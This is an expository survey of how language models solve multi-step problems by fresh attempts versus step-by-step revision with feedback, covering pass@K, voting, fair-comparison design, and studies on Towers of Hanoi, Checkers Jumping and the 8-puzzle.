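# Parallel and sequential solving of multi-step problems by language models, and when step-by-step feedback helps

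## Parallel and sequential solving, and what counts as feedback

A large language model can work on a multi-step problem in two ways. In parallel solving, it makes one or more complete attempts, each starting from the original problem, without feedback or access to any other attempt. In sequential solving, it works through steps, attempts or problems in order, with access to its earlier work and often to feedback on that work. Both ways can use extra computing power after training, a practice researchers call test-time scaling. When a model's first answer is wrong, for example, a developer can ask it again from scratch or show it the mistake and let it continue.

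### One puzzle, solved three ways

Take a sliding puzzle with five numbered tiles and one gap. A tile next to the gap can slide into it, and the aim is to turn the board on the left into the board on the right.

```
Start      Goal
4 1 3      1 2 3
_ 2 5      4 5 _
```

Four moves are enough: tile 4 slides down, tile 1 left, tile 2 up and tile 5 left.

In one pass, the model reads the problem and writes out a whole list of moves. Suppose it writes 4, 2, 1, 5. The second move is impossible because tile 2 is not next to the gap after tile 4 moves down. The remaining moves start from a board position that never occurred, and the model gets no sign of this.

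With five fresh attempts, the model receives the same problem five times and writes five lists. The model picks its words partly at random, so the lists will usually differ. One of them may be right even if the first is wrong, but someone still has to identify it.

When the model solves the puzzle one move at a time, a program checks each move and the model sees the result before proposing the next. The program would reject tile 2 at the second move, and the model could try tile 1 before any later move depended on the mistake. How much this helps depends on what the program checks. If the model had opened by sliding tile 2 to the left, a program that checked only the rules would have accepted the move because it is legal. To catch the mistake, the program would have to measure the distance to the goal, which the move increases from four moves to five.

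Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies charge for model use by the token. The prompt is the text that a model receives. The context is everything available to the model as it writes the next token: the prompt, its own output so far and, in sequential solving, earlier work and feedback. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one specially trained to write a long chain of thought. Feedback in a prompt affects the model only while it remains in the context, because it doesn't change the model's internal parameters.

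### Four meanings of "sequential"

Researchers use the word "sequential" for at least four different things, and some of them involve no feedback at all.

Sequential solving can mean a longer chain of thought. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) defines the sequential approach as writing long reasoning before an answer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also includes cases where the experimenter adds a cue such as "Wait" to the model's reasoning to make it continue. In the sliding puzzle, the model would reason about the board for longer before writing its single list of moves.

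Other papers use "sequential" to refer to the steps inside a solution. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes sequential scaling as splitting a problem into intermediate steps, each of which builds on the one before. These steps are checked only if there is also a verifier, meaning any program, set of tests, person or model that judges a step or an attempt. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a verifier to the intermediate steps to keep errors from accumulating, a risk that grows with the number of steps. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of self-correction by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, calls this generation-time correction and distinguishes it from post-hoc correction, which starts only after the model has finished its response.

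In recent work, "sequential" solving most often means post-hoc correction, in which the model completes an attempt at a problem and then makes another with the old one in the prompt. The feedback can be minimal. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) followed each answer to a mathematics problem with either the words "Please re-answer" or a request that the model look for faults in its response. They also tried passing on the errors that came up when code ran, but only for programming problems. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, leave out task-specific feedback altogether. Among the methods they study are Self-Refine, in which the model critiques its answer and revises accordingly, and Reasoning Cache, in which it summarises its answer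 and tries again from the summary. They also test a hybrid, Recursive Self-Aggregation, which keeps a pool of answers and has the model write each new one from a few old ones chosen at random. Such hybrids make the distinction between parallel and sequential solving less sharp in practice than in the definitions.

Finally, the sequence can consist of different problems. *EvaLearn* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and Fudan University, groups 648 problems into 182 sequences of seven, with most problems appearing in about two sequences. One sequence contains sliding puzzles with different grid sizes, symbols and starting positions. In one setting, the model's context for each new problem includes the earlier problems, its own solutions and a judge's comments on those solutions. The right second move in one puzzle doesn't help with another, so whatever carries over has to be more general,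 such as a way of keeping track of the empty square.

A result about one of these arrangements can't be assumed to hold for another, because they can succeed or fail for different reasons. A longer chain of thought adds no outside information, so if it stops improving answers to factual questions, that is weak evidence about whether a checker's report would help. Checking each step catches a mistake before later steps depend on it. Feedback on a finished attempt comes later and usually leaves the failed attempt in the context, where it can keep the model close to what it wrote before, a tendency called anchoring. If revision does worse than fresh attempts because of anchoring, that result applies to step-by-step checking only if a rejected step anchors the model in the same way, which needs separate evidence. Step-level checking also requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work. Such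 a verifier exists for sliding puzzles, but a computer program's tests often can't run until the program is complete.

### Several attempts, one answer

The standard measure of what fresh attempts can achieve is pass@K, the share of problems that at least one of K attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. For a chance p the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies to each problem before averaging over the whole set. The order matters because success rates can differ between problems. If a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and the other half never, its average success on a single attempt is again 30%, but its pass@5 is just under 50%, not 83%, because more attempts don't help with the problems it never solves.

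Experimenters don't know p exactly, so they estimate it from a sample. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem and counted the number c that passed the tests. They estimated the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds as 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that K programs drawn at random from the 200 all fail. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

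Pass@K makes the strong assumption that someone can recognise a right answer when it turns up. Chen and colleagues point out that the measure amounts to letting an oracle that already has the tests pick the answer. They tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions, on 164 programming problems, and it solved 37.7% with a single program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick among them, and 44.5% when the pick was based on the model's own average confidence in its tokens. So most of the gain from the extra attempts depended on having the tests. Codex is long out of date, but the distinction still matters. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@K minus the success rate that a given selection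 method reaches, so the gap closes only if the method always picks a right answer when there is one.

Best-of-N, one of two selection methods that recur in the experiments, makes N attempts and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. Its accuracy equals pass@N if the verifier is perfect but can be far lower if the verifier is poor.

Majority vote takes the most common answer among the attempts, so it needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method as self-consistency, recommends 5 or 10 attempts as a starting point, because accuracy tends to level off soon after. Whether the right answer wins also depends on how often the wrong attempts agree with each other. With the same five attempts, each with a 30% chance of being right, two right answers are enough to win if the wrong attempts all end in different answers,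 and the model produces at least two about 47% of the time. If the wrong attempts all end in the same answer, at least three attempts must be right, which happens about 16% of the time. Voting then does worse than a single attempt, although pass@5 is 83% in both cases.

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers match. Two correct solutions to the sliding puzzle may differ because one includes unnecessary moves. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) notes the same difficulty with open-ended tasks, where there is no clear way to count votes. Gu and colleagues therefore used majority vote for competition mathematics, where every answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, and best-of-N for programming, where a program's score was the number of tests it passed.

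### Kinds of feedback

Feedback here means information about earlier work that the model did not produce while doing that work. This includes a separate critique, even one written by the same model, but not second thoughts in the middle of a chain of thought. The amount of information in feedback varies, as the faulty list of moves from the sliding puzzle shows.

| Content of the feedback | Example for the list 4, 2, 1, 5 |
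|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The list does not solve the puzzle. |
| Location of the error | The second move fails. |
| Diagnosis | Tile 2 does not touch the gap after the first move, so it cannot slide. |
| Hint towards the answer | Try tile 1 as the second move. |

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that classifies feedback by source, format, timing and other properties, gives a verdict of just "good" or "bad" as its simple example. A hint provides much more information, because it includes part of the solution. If a model succeeds after a strong enough hint, the credit belongs largely to whoever wrote the hint, and that person or program may have needed the answer to write it.

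*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether richer feedback helps a model solve railway puzzles, in which it adds pieces of track to a board and a simulator then runs all the cars at once. Over three runs of 180 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra solved 22.8% on the first attempt. Within five attempts, it solved 36.1% when told only that the layout had failed, 35.4% when told the type of error and the cells where it occurred, 37.8% when given text descriptions of three moments in the failed run, and 39.6% when given three images of the run. With five fresh attempts and no feedback, it solved 36.5%. Telling the model where the error occurred therefore helped no more than telling it only that the layout had failed, and only the images had a measurable advantage over either. The study used one model for this comparison and one family of puzzles, so the ranking may well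 differ for other models or puzzles.

A message that asks for a revision usually contains more than feedback. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026), a study of mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, separates four parts of such a message: an instruction to produce a correct proof, a notice that the previous attempt failed, the failed proof, and the error message from the proof checker. Each part can help or hurt by itself, so if a message contains all four and the success rate changes, we can't tell which part caused the change.

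How far feedback can be trusted depends on its source. A program gives the same result every time, but only on what it checks. Gu and colleagues showed their models the errors from a set of public tests, and code that passed all of these could still fail the private tests that decided the score. This is less of a problem with a proof checker for Lean, because acceptance establishes the formal statement itself. People can judge work that no program can, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe human judgements as often expensive, noisy and hard to scale. Another language model is cheaper and can comment on almost anything, but its scores are also noisy, and it often accepts wrong answers. Much also depends on what information the critic has. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares critics with and without the grading criteria, measuring the share of problems solved within K attempts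 when feedback follows each failure.

Feedback can also come from the model itself. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no evidence that a model can improve its answers on general tasks with feedback from its own prompted critique. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than solving, for example listing politicians born in New York, since one can verify each name separately. Correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, and that models could generally use good feedback when they had it. The survey predates the spread of reasoning models, so it is better evidence about where to look for the difficulty than about how large it is now.

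### What a fair comparison needs

Many claims that feedback helps come from comparing a model that gets one attempt with a model that gets several attempts with feedback. The extra attempts alone would raise the success rate. In *CAPRI* (2026), a study of proof repair in the proof assistant Isabelle, a single request produced 22 valid repairs out of 36, while a procedure with error messages and up to three further requests produced 31. *CAPRI* states that its results cannot establish whether the extra requests or the error messages caused the improvement.

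Separating the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts requires a control that gets the same number of attempts without feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how much this control can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of 378 Python tasks on the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each time seeing the failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points. With the same number of retries from the original prompt alone, it solved 74.9%, so retrying with feedback did 6.1 points worse than making fresh attempts. This comparison measures the combined effect of showing the model its failed attempt and the feedback. Measuring what the information in the feedback contributes requires another condition that keeps the failed attempt but removes that information, much like a placebo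 in a drug trial.

A fair comparison also needs to use the same method of picking the final answer for parallel and sequential solving. In the simplest set-up, the answer is chosen from fresh attempts by majority vote or best-of-N selection, while a chain of revisions just returns its last answer, even if an earlier one was right. Gu and colleagues therefore applied the same selection method to both. This narrowed the gap between them in programming but did not close it.

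A comparison can also unfairly favour the sequential procedure. If the procedure stops as soon as a verifier accepts an attempt, it is using the verifier to select its answer, even if the only feedback the model receives is "wrong". It should therefore be compared with a set of fresh attempts from which the same verifier can choose. If it is compared with a majority vote instead, any advantage could come from the verifier as well as from the feedback. Kamoi and colleagues make a related criticism of RCI, an early self-correction method. It used the correct answers, which are not available in real use, to decide when to stop, so the model had no opportunity to turn a right answer into a wrong one. They also found that some methods were tested against weak first answers. In Self-Refine, some prompts for the first answer contained examples with wrong labels, while the prompts for revision had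 proper instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from better prompts.

An equal budget is hard to define because one can count attempts, tokens, money or time. The same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. In Li and Li's experiments with Qwen3.6-27B, a sequential attempt, with failed proofs and error messages in its prompt, averaged about 9,100 input tokens, against 115 for a fresh attempt. Counting only the tokens the model writes would leave out this difference. Time also differs, because fresh attempts can all run at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before it.

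On the railway puzzles, which method scored higher depended on how the budget was set. At five attempts each, revision with feedback in the form of three images scored 3.1 points higher than fresh attempts, a difference just short of statistical significance. Li and colleagues then fixed the budget at 40,000 tokens per puzzle, counting input and output, and allowed as many fresh attempts as fitted, up to 64. Fresh attempts solved 40.6% and revision with images 39.1%, again too small a difference to show which was better.

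## Towers of Hanoi: voting on each of a million steps

Small error rates add up quickly in a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 200 steps it is 0.95^200, or about 0.004%.

Five fresh attempts raise the chance of at least one flawless solution to about 89% for 20 steps, but only to 0.02% for 200. Checking each step helps far more on the 200-step problem. If a program catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try at it, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of a flawless solution is then 0.9975^20, or about 95%, for 20 steps, and 0.9975^200, or about 61%, for 200.

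| Method | Success, 20 steps | Success, 200 steps | Steps written for the 20-step problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 36% | 0.004% | 20 |
| Five fresh attempts | 89% | 0.02% | 100 |
| Perfect check and one retry per step | 95% | 61% | about 21 |

The model would need about 26,600 fresh attempts, or 5.3 million steps, to reach 61% on the 200-step problem with fresh attempts alone, compared with about 210 steps for a full run with step-level checks. A fresh attempt discards the correct steps along with the wrong one, while a retry at one step keeps everything before it. The retry can use the same prompt as the first try, with no explanation of what went wrong. The gain in this example therefore comes from checking early and doesn't require the model to learn anything from the check.

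The calculation assumes that someone has already divided the problem into steps, that the check takes no compute and is never wrong, and that errors are independent, so a model that fails a step once is no more likely to fail it again. The last assumption is doubtful even within a single reply. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured accuracy on long repetitive tasks and found that a fixed success rate raised to the power of the length fitted the results poorly. They suggest that errors in the same output are correlated, and they propose a curve that stays close to 100% for short tasks before it falls. The percentages above are best read as an illustration of how length matters.

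### A puzzle that gets longer without getting harder

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 20 need 1,048,575. The same simple rule determines every move, however many disks there are.

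The puzzle became a standard test of long solutions after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave it to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models had to list every move in one reply, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) puts the start of the sharp decline at around eight disks. When nothing checks the moves, a model can continue long after making an error. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then an illegal one. It continued for 40 more moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the target peg.

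Shojaee and colleagues took the collapse as evidence of a limit on reasoning, partly because the models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took it as support for the view that such models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems they were trained on. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. In a preliminary test, the same generation of models wrote short programs that solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. A model that can write the program evidently has the method, so its failure must lie in carrying out the method move by move.

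Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and put an explicit algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They attribute the collapse to small errors that accumulate in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its context.

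Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar collapses across nine kinds of puzzle in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that an abrupt drop points to shallow pattern matching. This doesn't follow for Towers of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model got one move in 1,000 wrong at every puzzle size, its chance of a flawless solution would be 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12, so it would appear to collapse even though its skill at each move stayed the same.

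### One model call for each move

If the failures come from accumulated slips, correcting them one move at a time should allow much longer solutions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER to do this. It makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model must reply with the next move and the resulting position. A program passes only that move and position to the next call, so the context stays short however long the solution becomes.

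MAKER samples a language model several times for each move and counts identical replies as votes. It stops sampling for that move when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards any reply that is too long or badly formed and samples again, on the theory that such replies are a sign of confused reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.

The effect of the voting can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let p be the chance that a reply is right, and suppose that all the wrong replies agree with each other. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new series ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Since the first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the chance that the vote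 picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. The 20-disk puzzle takes slightly more than a million moves, so a run has about 1.08 errors on average and about a one in three chance of being flawless. With k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of a flawless run is about 99%. Raising the required lead k by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead to keep about the same chance of a flawless run. At k = 4, each move takes 4.1 votes on average, or about 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

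### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got single moves wrong on a random sample of positions. The error rates stayed stable as the number of disks increased, and some small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate among the proprietary models and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the full puzzle, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars.

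Their calculation gave k = 3 for a 95% chance of a flawless run with GPT-4.1 mini. The formula above gives the same k for any error rate between about 0.02% and 0.36%. In the run, the error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 for replies of normal length, but about one in ten for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. MAKER discarded any reply over 750 tokens. At one error per 1,000 moves, a run without voting would contain about a thousand wrong moves.

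MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. It used at least three replies per move, or more than three million calls in total, and settled nearly every move with three votes or slightly more. One successful run can't confirm that the chance of success was 95%. The individual votes are better evidence, because the number of undecided moves fell steadily with each extra round, as the theory predicts.

The choice of one move per call also follows from a formula. Let s be the number of moves in the task, c the cost of generating one of them and m the number of moves in each call. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as approximately

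c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

The cost rises exponentially with m because two long replies have to match on every move to count as votes for the same answer. If p is 0.99 and k stays fixed, 10 moves per call cost about 9% more than one, 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. If p is 0.999, even 1,000 moves per call cost only 2.7 times as much as one. The formula also leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call, and that cost favours somewhat larger pieces. The stronger reason for very small pieces is that p tends to fall as a reply gets longer.

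### Votes in place of feedback

MAKER works sequentially from one move to the next, since each call starts from the position that the previous move produced. Within a move, it works in parallel, because the votes are independent samples. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as random redundancy, in contrast to a deterministic check. No call is told that an earlier move was wrong, and no program checks the moves against the rules of the puzzle. However, the program that reads the replies checks their format and rejects any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice.

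The run therefore shows how far a system can go on early correction alone, but a real check would have helped at move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Some replies read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of the competing answers contained this same illegal move and differed only in the position they gave afterwards, so MAKER counted them as separate answers and split the wrong votes between them. A few lines of code that checked moves against the rules could have rejected both immediately.

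Samples of the same prompt can evidently share mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues tested for this by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would produce one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. They found many more when they used a high length limit and a lenient program that repaired badly formed replies. Discarding those replies reduced the number, and that reduction mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

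### A strategy in every prompt

Each of the million prompts contained a complete strategy for the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. The model had to read the position, apply the strategy and write out the new position, but it never had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to separate execution from what they call insight, and they report that models most often suggest this same strategy when the prompt doesn't supply one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as flawless execution of a known plan.

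The method depends on giving the model the recipe, which defines each step and ensures that it has only one right answer, so votes can match exactly. The recipe also lets the experimenters measure p in advance, because they can compute the correct move for any position. In the sliding puzzle described earlier, a model without a plan could choose among several legal moves, and the most popular one might not lead towards the goal.

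The earlier failures also occurred with the algorithm in the prompt, so the algorithm alone can't explain MAKER's success. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) make a more careful comparison. They gave several models the optimal strategy for two puzzles and varied only whether the models carried it out in one reply, in stretches of several moves with a restart after each, or with one call per move. One call per move was generally the most reliable, even without voting. GPT-5.2 was an exception and did better on larger puzzles when it could write several moves before each restart.

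### When most votes are wrong

As with votes on whole answers, voting on a move lowers accuracy if p is below one half and the wrong replies agree. If the right move has a 40% chance, requiring a lead of 3 votes reduces its chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces it to less than 2%. The run can fail even if p is high on average, because a single bad step is enough to end it.

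Pushkin and Abbé found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue checkers sit in a row with one empty cell between the two colours, which have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, so 13 checkers of each colour need only 195. They ran OpenAI's o4-mini 50 times at each size. They put the strategy in the prompt and used the same kind of voting as MAKER at k = 3.

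| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting thus failed completely on a task about 5,000 times shorter than the one MAKER solved. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16, which shows how much a few steps can matter. Different models mostly struggled with different steps, so votes from a mixture of models might share fewer errors.

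The last column of the table shows LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. LEAD first collects several votes on the next move and accepts the move if the votes are unanimous. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and the system votes on the disputed move as it appears in these longer replies. The model can get a step right when it starts from an earlier position, even if it gets that step wrong in isolation. LEAD also works without outside feedback, but it uses many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting.

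Pushkin and Abbé's experiment doesn't fully answer MAKER, because it compared LEAD with voting alone and left out MAKER's filter for bad replies. They doubt that the filter would catch systematic errors, but in the hardest cases they describe, the model usually lost or added a checker in a long row of one colour, which left a board of the wrong length. Counting the checkers would have rejected these boards, just as MAKER's filter for Towers of Hanoi rejected positions with missing or duplicate disks. They didn't test whether enough correct replies would have remained. The finding about voting still holds, and it suggests that a low-compute check on the result of a step can help more than additional votes.

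*Odds Law* (2026) treats shared errors more generally. If γ is the correlation between any two votes, then n votes are about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are about as informative as ten independent ones. Correlation alone only slows the vote down, as long as no shared cause pushes accuracy on a question below one half. If one does, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

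*DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a single model scored 70.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a majority vote over five sampled whole answers scored 56.7%. It attributes the loss to problems that the model usually gets wrong. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is four problems, and chance may account for part of it.

### Tasks without a given list of steps

Few real tasks come with every step specified, and finding the steps may be harder than carrying them out. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having a model find the steps, using multiplication of large numbers. One group of model calls proposes ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results, and a second group votes on the proposals. The system then splits the smaller problems in the same way, up to a fixed depth. Other calls solve the smallest pieces, and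 further votes choose among the solutions and the combined answers. With GPT-4.1 mini in every role and enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Both scores rose with the number of votes.

This is an easy test, because schoolbooks contain good ways to break up a multiplication and the solutions are far shorter than a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided into suitable steps with reasonable resources. Pushkin and Abbé's work doesn't settle this either, since their prompts also contained the strategy.

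Smaller steps are not always better. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language models on long tasks, a plan made at the start works well only while the environment stays predictable, and dividing the task very finely can leave a step with instructions that no longer fit what it has to do. The alternative the survey describes is to plan one step, observe the result and then plan again. Unlike MAKER's voting, observing the result brings in information from outside the model.

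## The 8-puzzle: feedback on failed move sequences

The 8-puzzle is a larger version of the sliding puzzle described earlier, with eight numbered tiles and a gap on a 3-by-3 board. Unlike Towers of Hanoi, it has no short rule that gives every move, so the solver has to find a sequence of moves as well as keep track of the tiles. The board has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and the hardest need 31 moves.

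Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random 8-puzzles to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The models had to write a complete list of moves without running code or using other tools, within 30 minutes and 64,000 tokens per reply. They divided the puzzles into five groups of ten by the length of the shortest solution.

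Each model tried every puzzle with three prompts. The zero-shot prompt contained only the rules, the goal and the answer format. The chain-of-thought prompt added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The algorithm-of-thought prompt showed the same three examples solved by a search that prioritizes moves reducing the Manhattan distance, the total number of rows and columns between the tiles and their goal positions.

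Most first attempts failed. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the zero-shot prompt, 22% with chain of thought and 30% with algorithm of thought. GPT-5-mini's best result was also about 8%, with the zero-shot prompt. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly by making illegal moves, a sign that they had lost track of the board.

### Retrying from the last valid board

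After a failure, a program worked out the furthest valid position. This was the position just before the mistake if the model had made an illegal move or returned to an earlier board, or the position after the last move if the model had stopped too soon. The model then had up to three more attempts, each starting from the position the previous one had reached. Schepanowski and Ling ran these retries under three conditions, always starting from the same failed first attempt.

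| Condition | What the model received for a retry |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The saved board, as if it were a new puzzle |
| Specific | The saved board and the error, such as an illegal move of tile 1 |
| Suggestive | The saved board, the error and the length of the shortest solution from there |

One of their examples shows how much a saved board can be worth.

```
Start      After 7 moves      Goal
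6 2 1      5 6 1              1 2 3
_ 7 3      2 _ 3              4 5 6
5 4 8      4 7 8              7 8 _
```

The model wrote a list of 18 moves. The first seven were legal, but the eighth moved tile 1, which was not next to the gap. The suggestive prompt included the board after the seven legal moves, the illegal move and the length of the shortest solution from there, 12 moves. The model replied with a correct 12-move solution, tile 6 followed by exactly the 11 remaining moves from its first list, so the original answer had left out only one move. The prompt did not include the first list, so the model produced those 11 moves again without seeing them.

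Saved moves are not always this useful, because the program checks only whether a move is legal, not whether it helps. In another example, GPT-5-Thinking ran out of time on a puzzle that needed 22 moves. Its next attempt made eight legal moves and then looped. The model then resumed from a board that was still 21 moves from the goal. Nine more legal moves brought it to 16 moves away, but the last attempt timed out again.

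### What the retries gained

GPT-5-Thinking had the best result with the algorithm-of-thought prompt and suggestive feedback, where its success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Its success rate increased with fuller feedback under both this prompt and the zero-shot prompt.

Gemini and GPT-5-mini each solved at most 18% of the puzzles. Both reached that rate in the repeat condition, where the model wasn't told that an earlier attempt had failed, Gemini with the zero-shot prompt and GPT-5-mini with chain of thought. Gemini also reached 18% with algorithm of thought and suggestive feedback. Llama still solved none.

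| Model at its best | Solved | Minutes | Tokens | Moves | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking, suggestive | 34 of 50 | 23.9 | 75,284 | 48.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat | 9 of 50 | 6.7 | 58,651 | 30.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, repeat | 9 of 50 | 9.9 | 44,272 | 28.4 | 19.1 |

The times, token counts and move counts in the table are averages over solved puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking used about 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle, and took 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Some of the extra moves come from saving progress, since a legal detour stays in the solution. Average time and token use were higher over all 50 puzzles, so dividing the totals, including failures, by the 34 solved puzzles gives more than 35 minutes and 110,000 tokens per solution.

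Schepanowski and Ling conclude from the 18% peaks that the main benefit for these two models came from saving progress and asking again, rather than from the content of the feedback. These are separate benefits, but many experiments provide them together. A saved board corrects the model's mistakes about where the tiles are and may leave less of the puzzle to solve, whether or not the prompt mentions an error. A message about the error can help only if it contains something the model can't already see on the board.

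The specific message contained very little information of that kind. If the model has the correct board, it can determine that tile 1 is not next to the gap. The warning about a loop was hardly more useful, because the program cleared its record of visited boards before each retry. The length of the shortest solution was informative, but a program had to solve the puzzle to supply it. The weak effect of feedback on Gemini and GPT-5-mini is therefore poor evidence about how a message explaining what was wrong with a plan would affect them.

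More detailed feedback sometimes coincided with lower success. With chain of thought, both GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-mini did worse with specific feedback than with repetition, and worse still with suggestive feedback. Each puzzle accounts for two percentage points and each condition ran only once, so chance may explain part of the decline, although it occurred in both models. Schepanowski and Ling did not test what caused it.

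A message can also direct a model to the wrong part of the problem. Li and colleagues examined GPT-6.1 Terra's first revisions of 417 failed railway layouts. When the model was given images of the failed run, it removed the fault they showed in 175 cases, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. Only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. The visible fault often arose because the routes didn't fit together, so a local repair moved the conflict to another part of the board.

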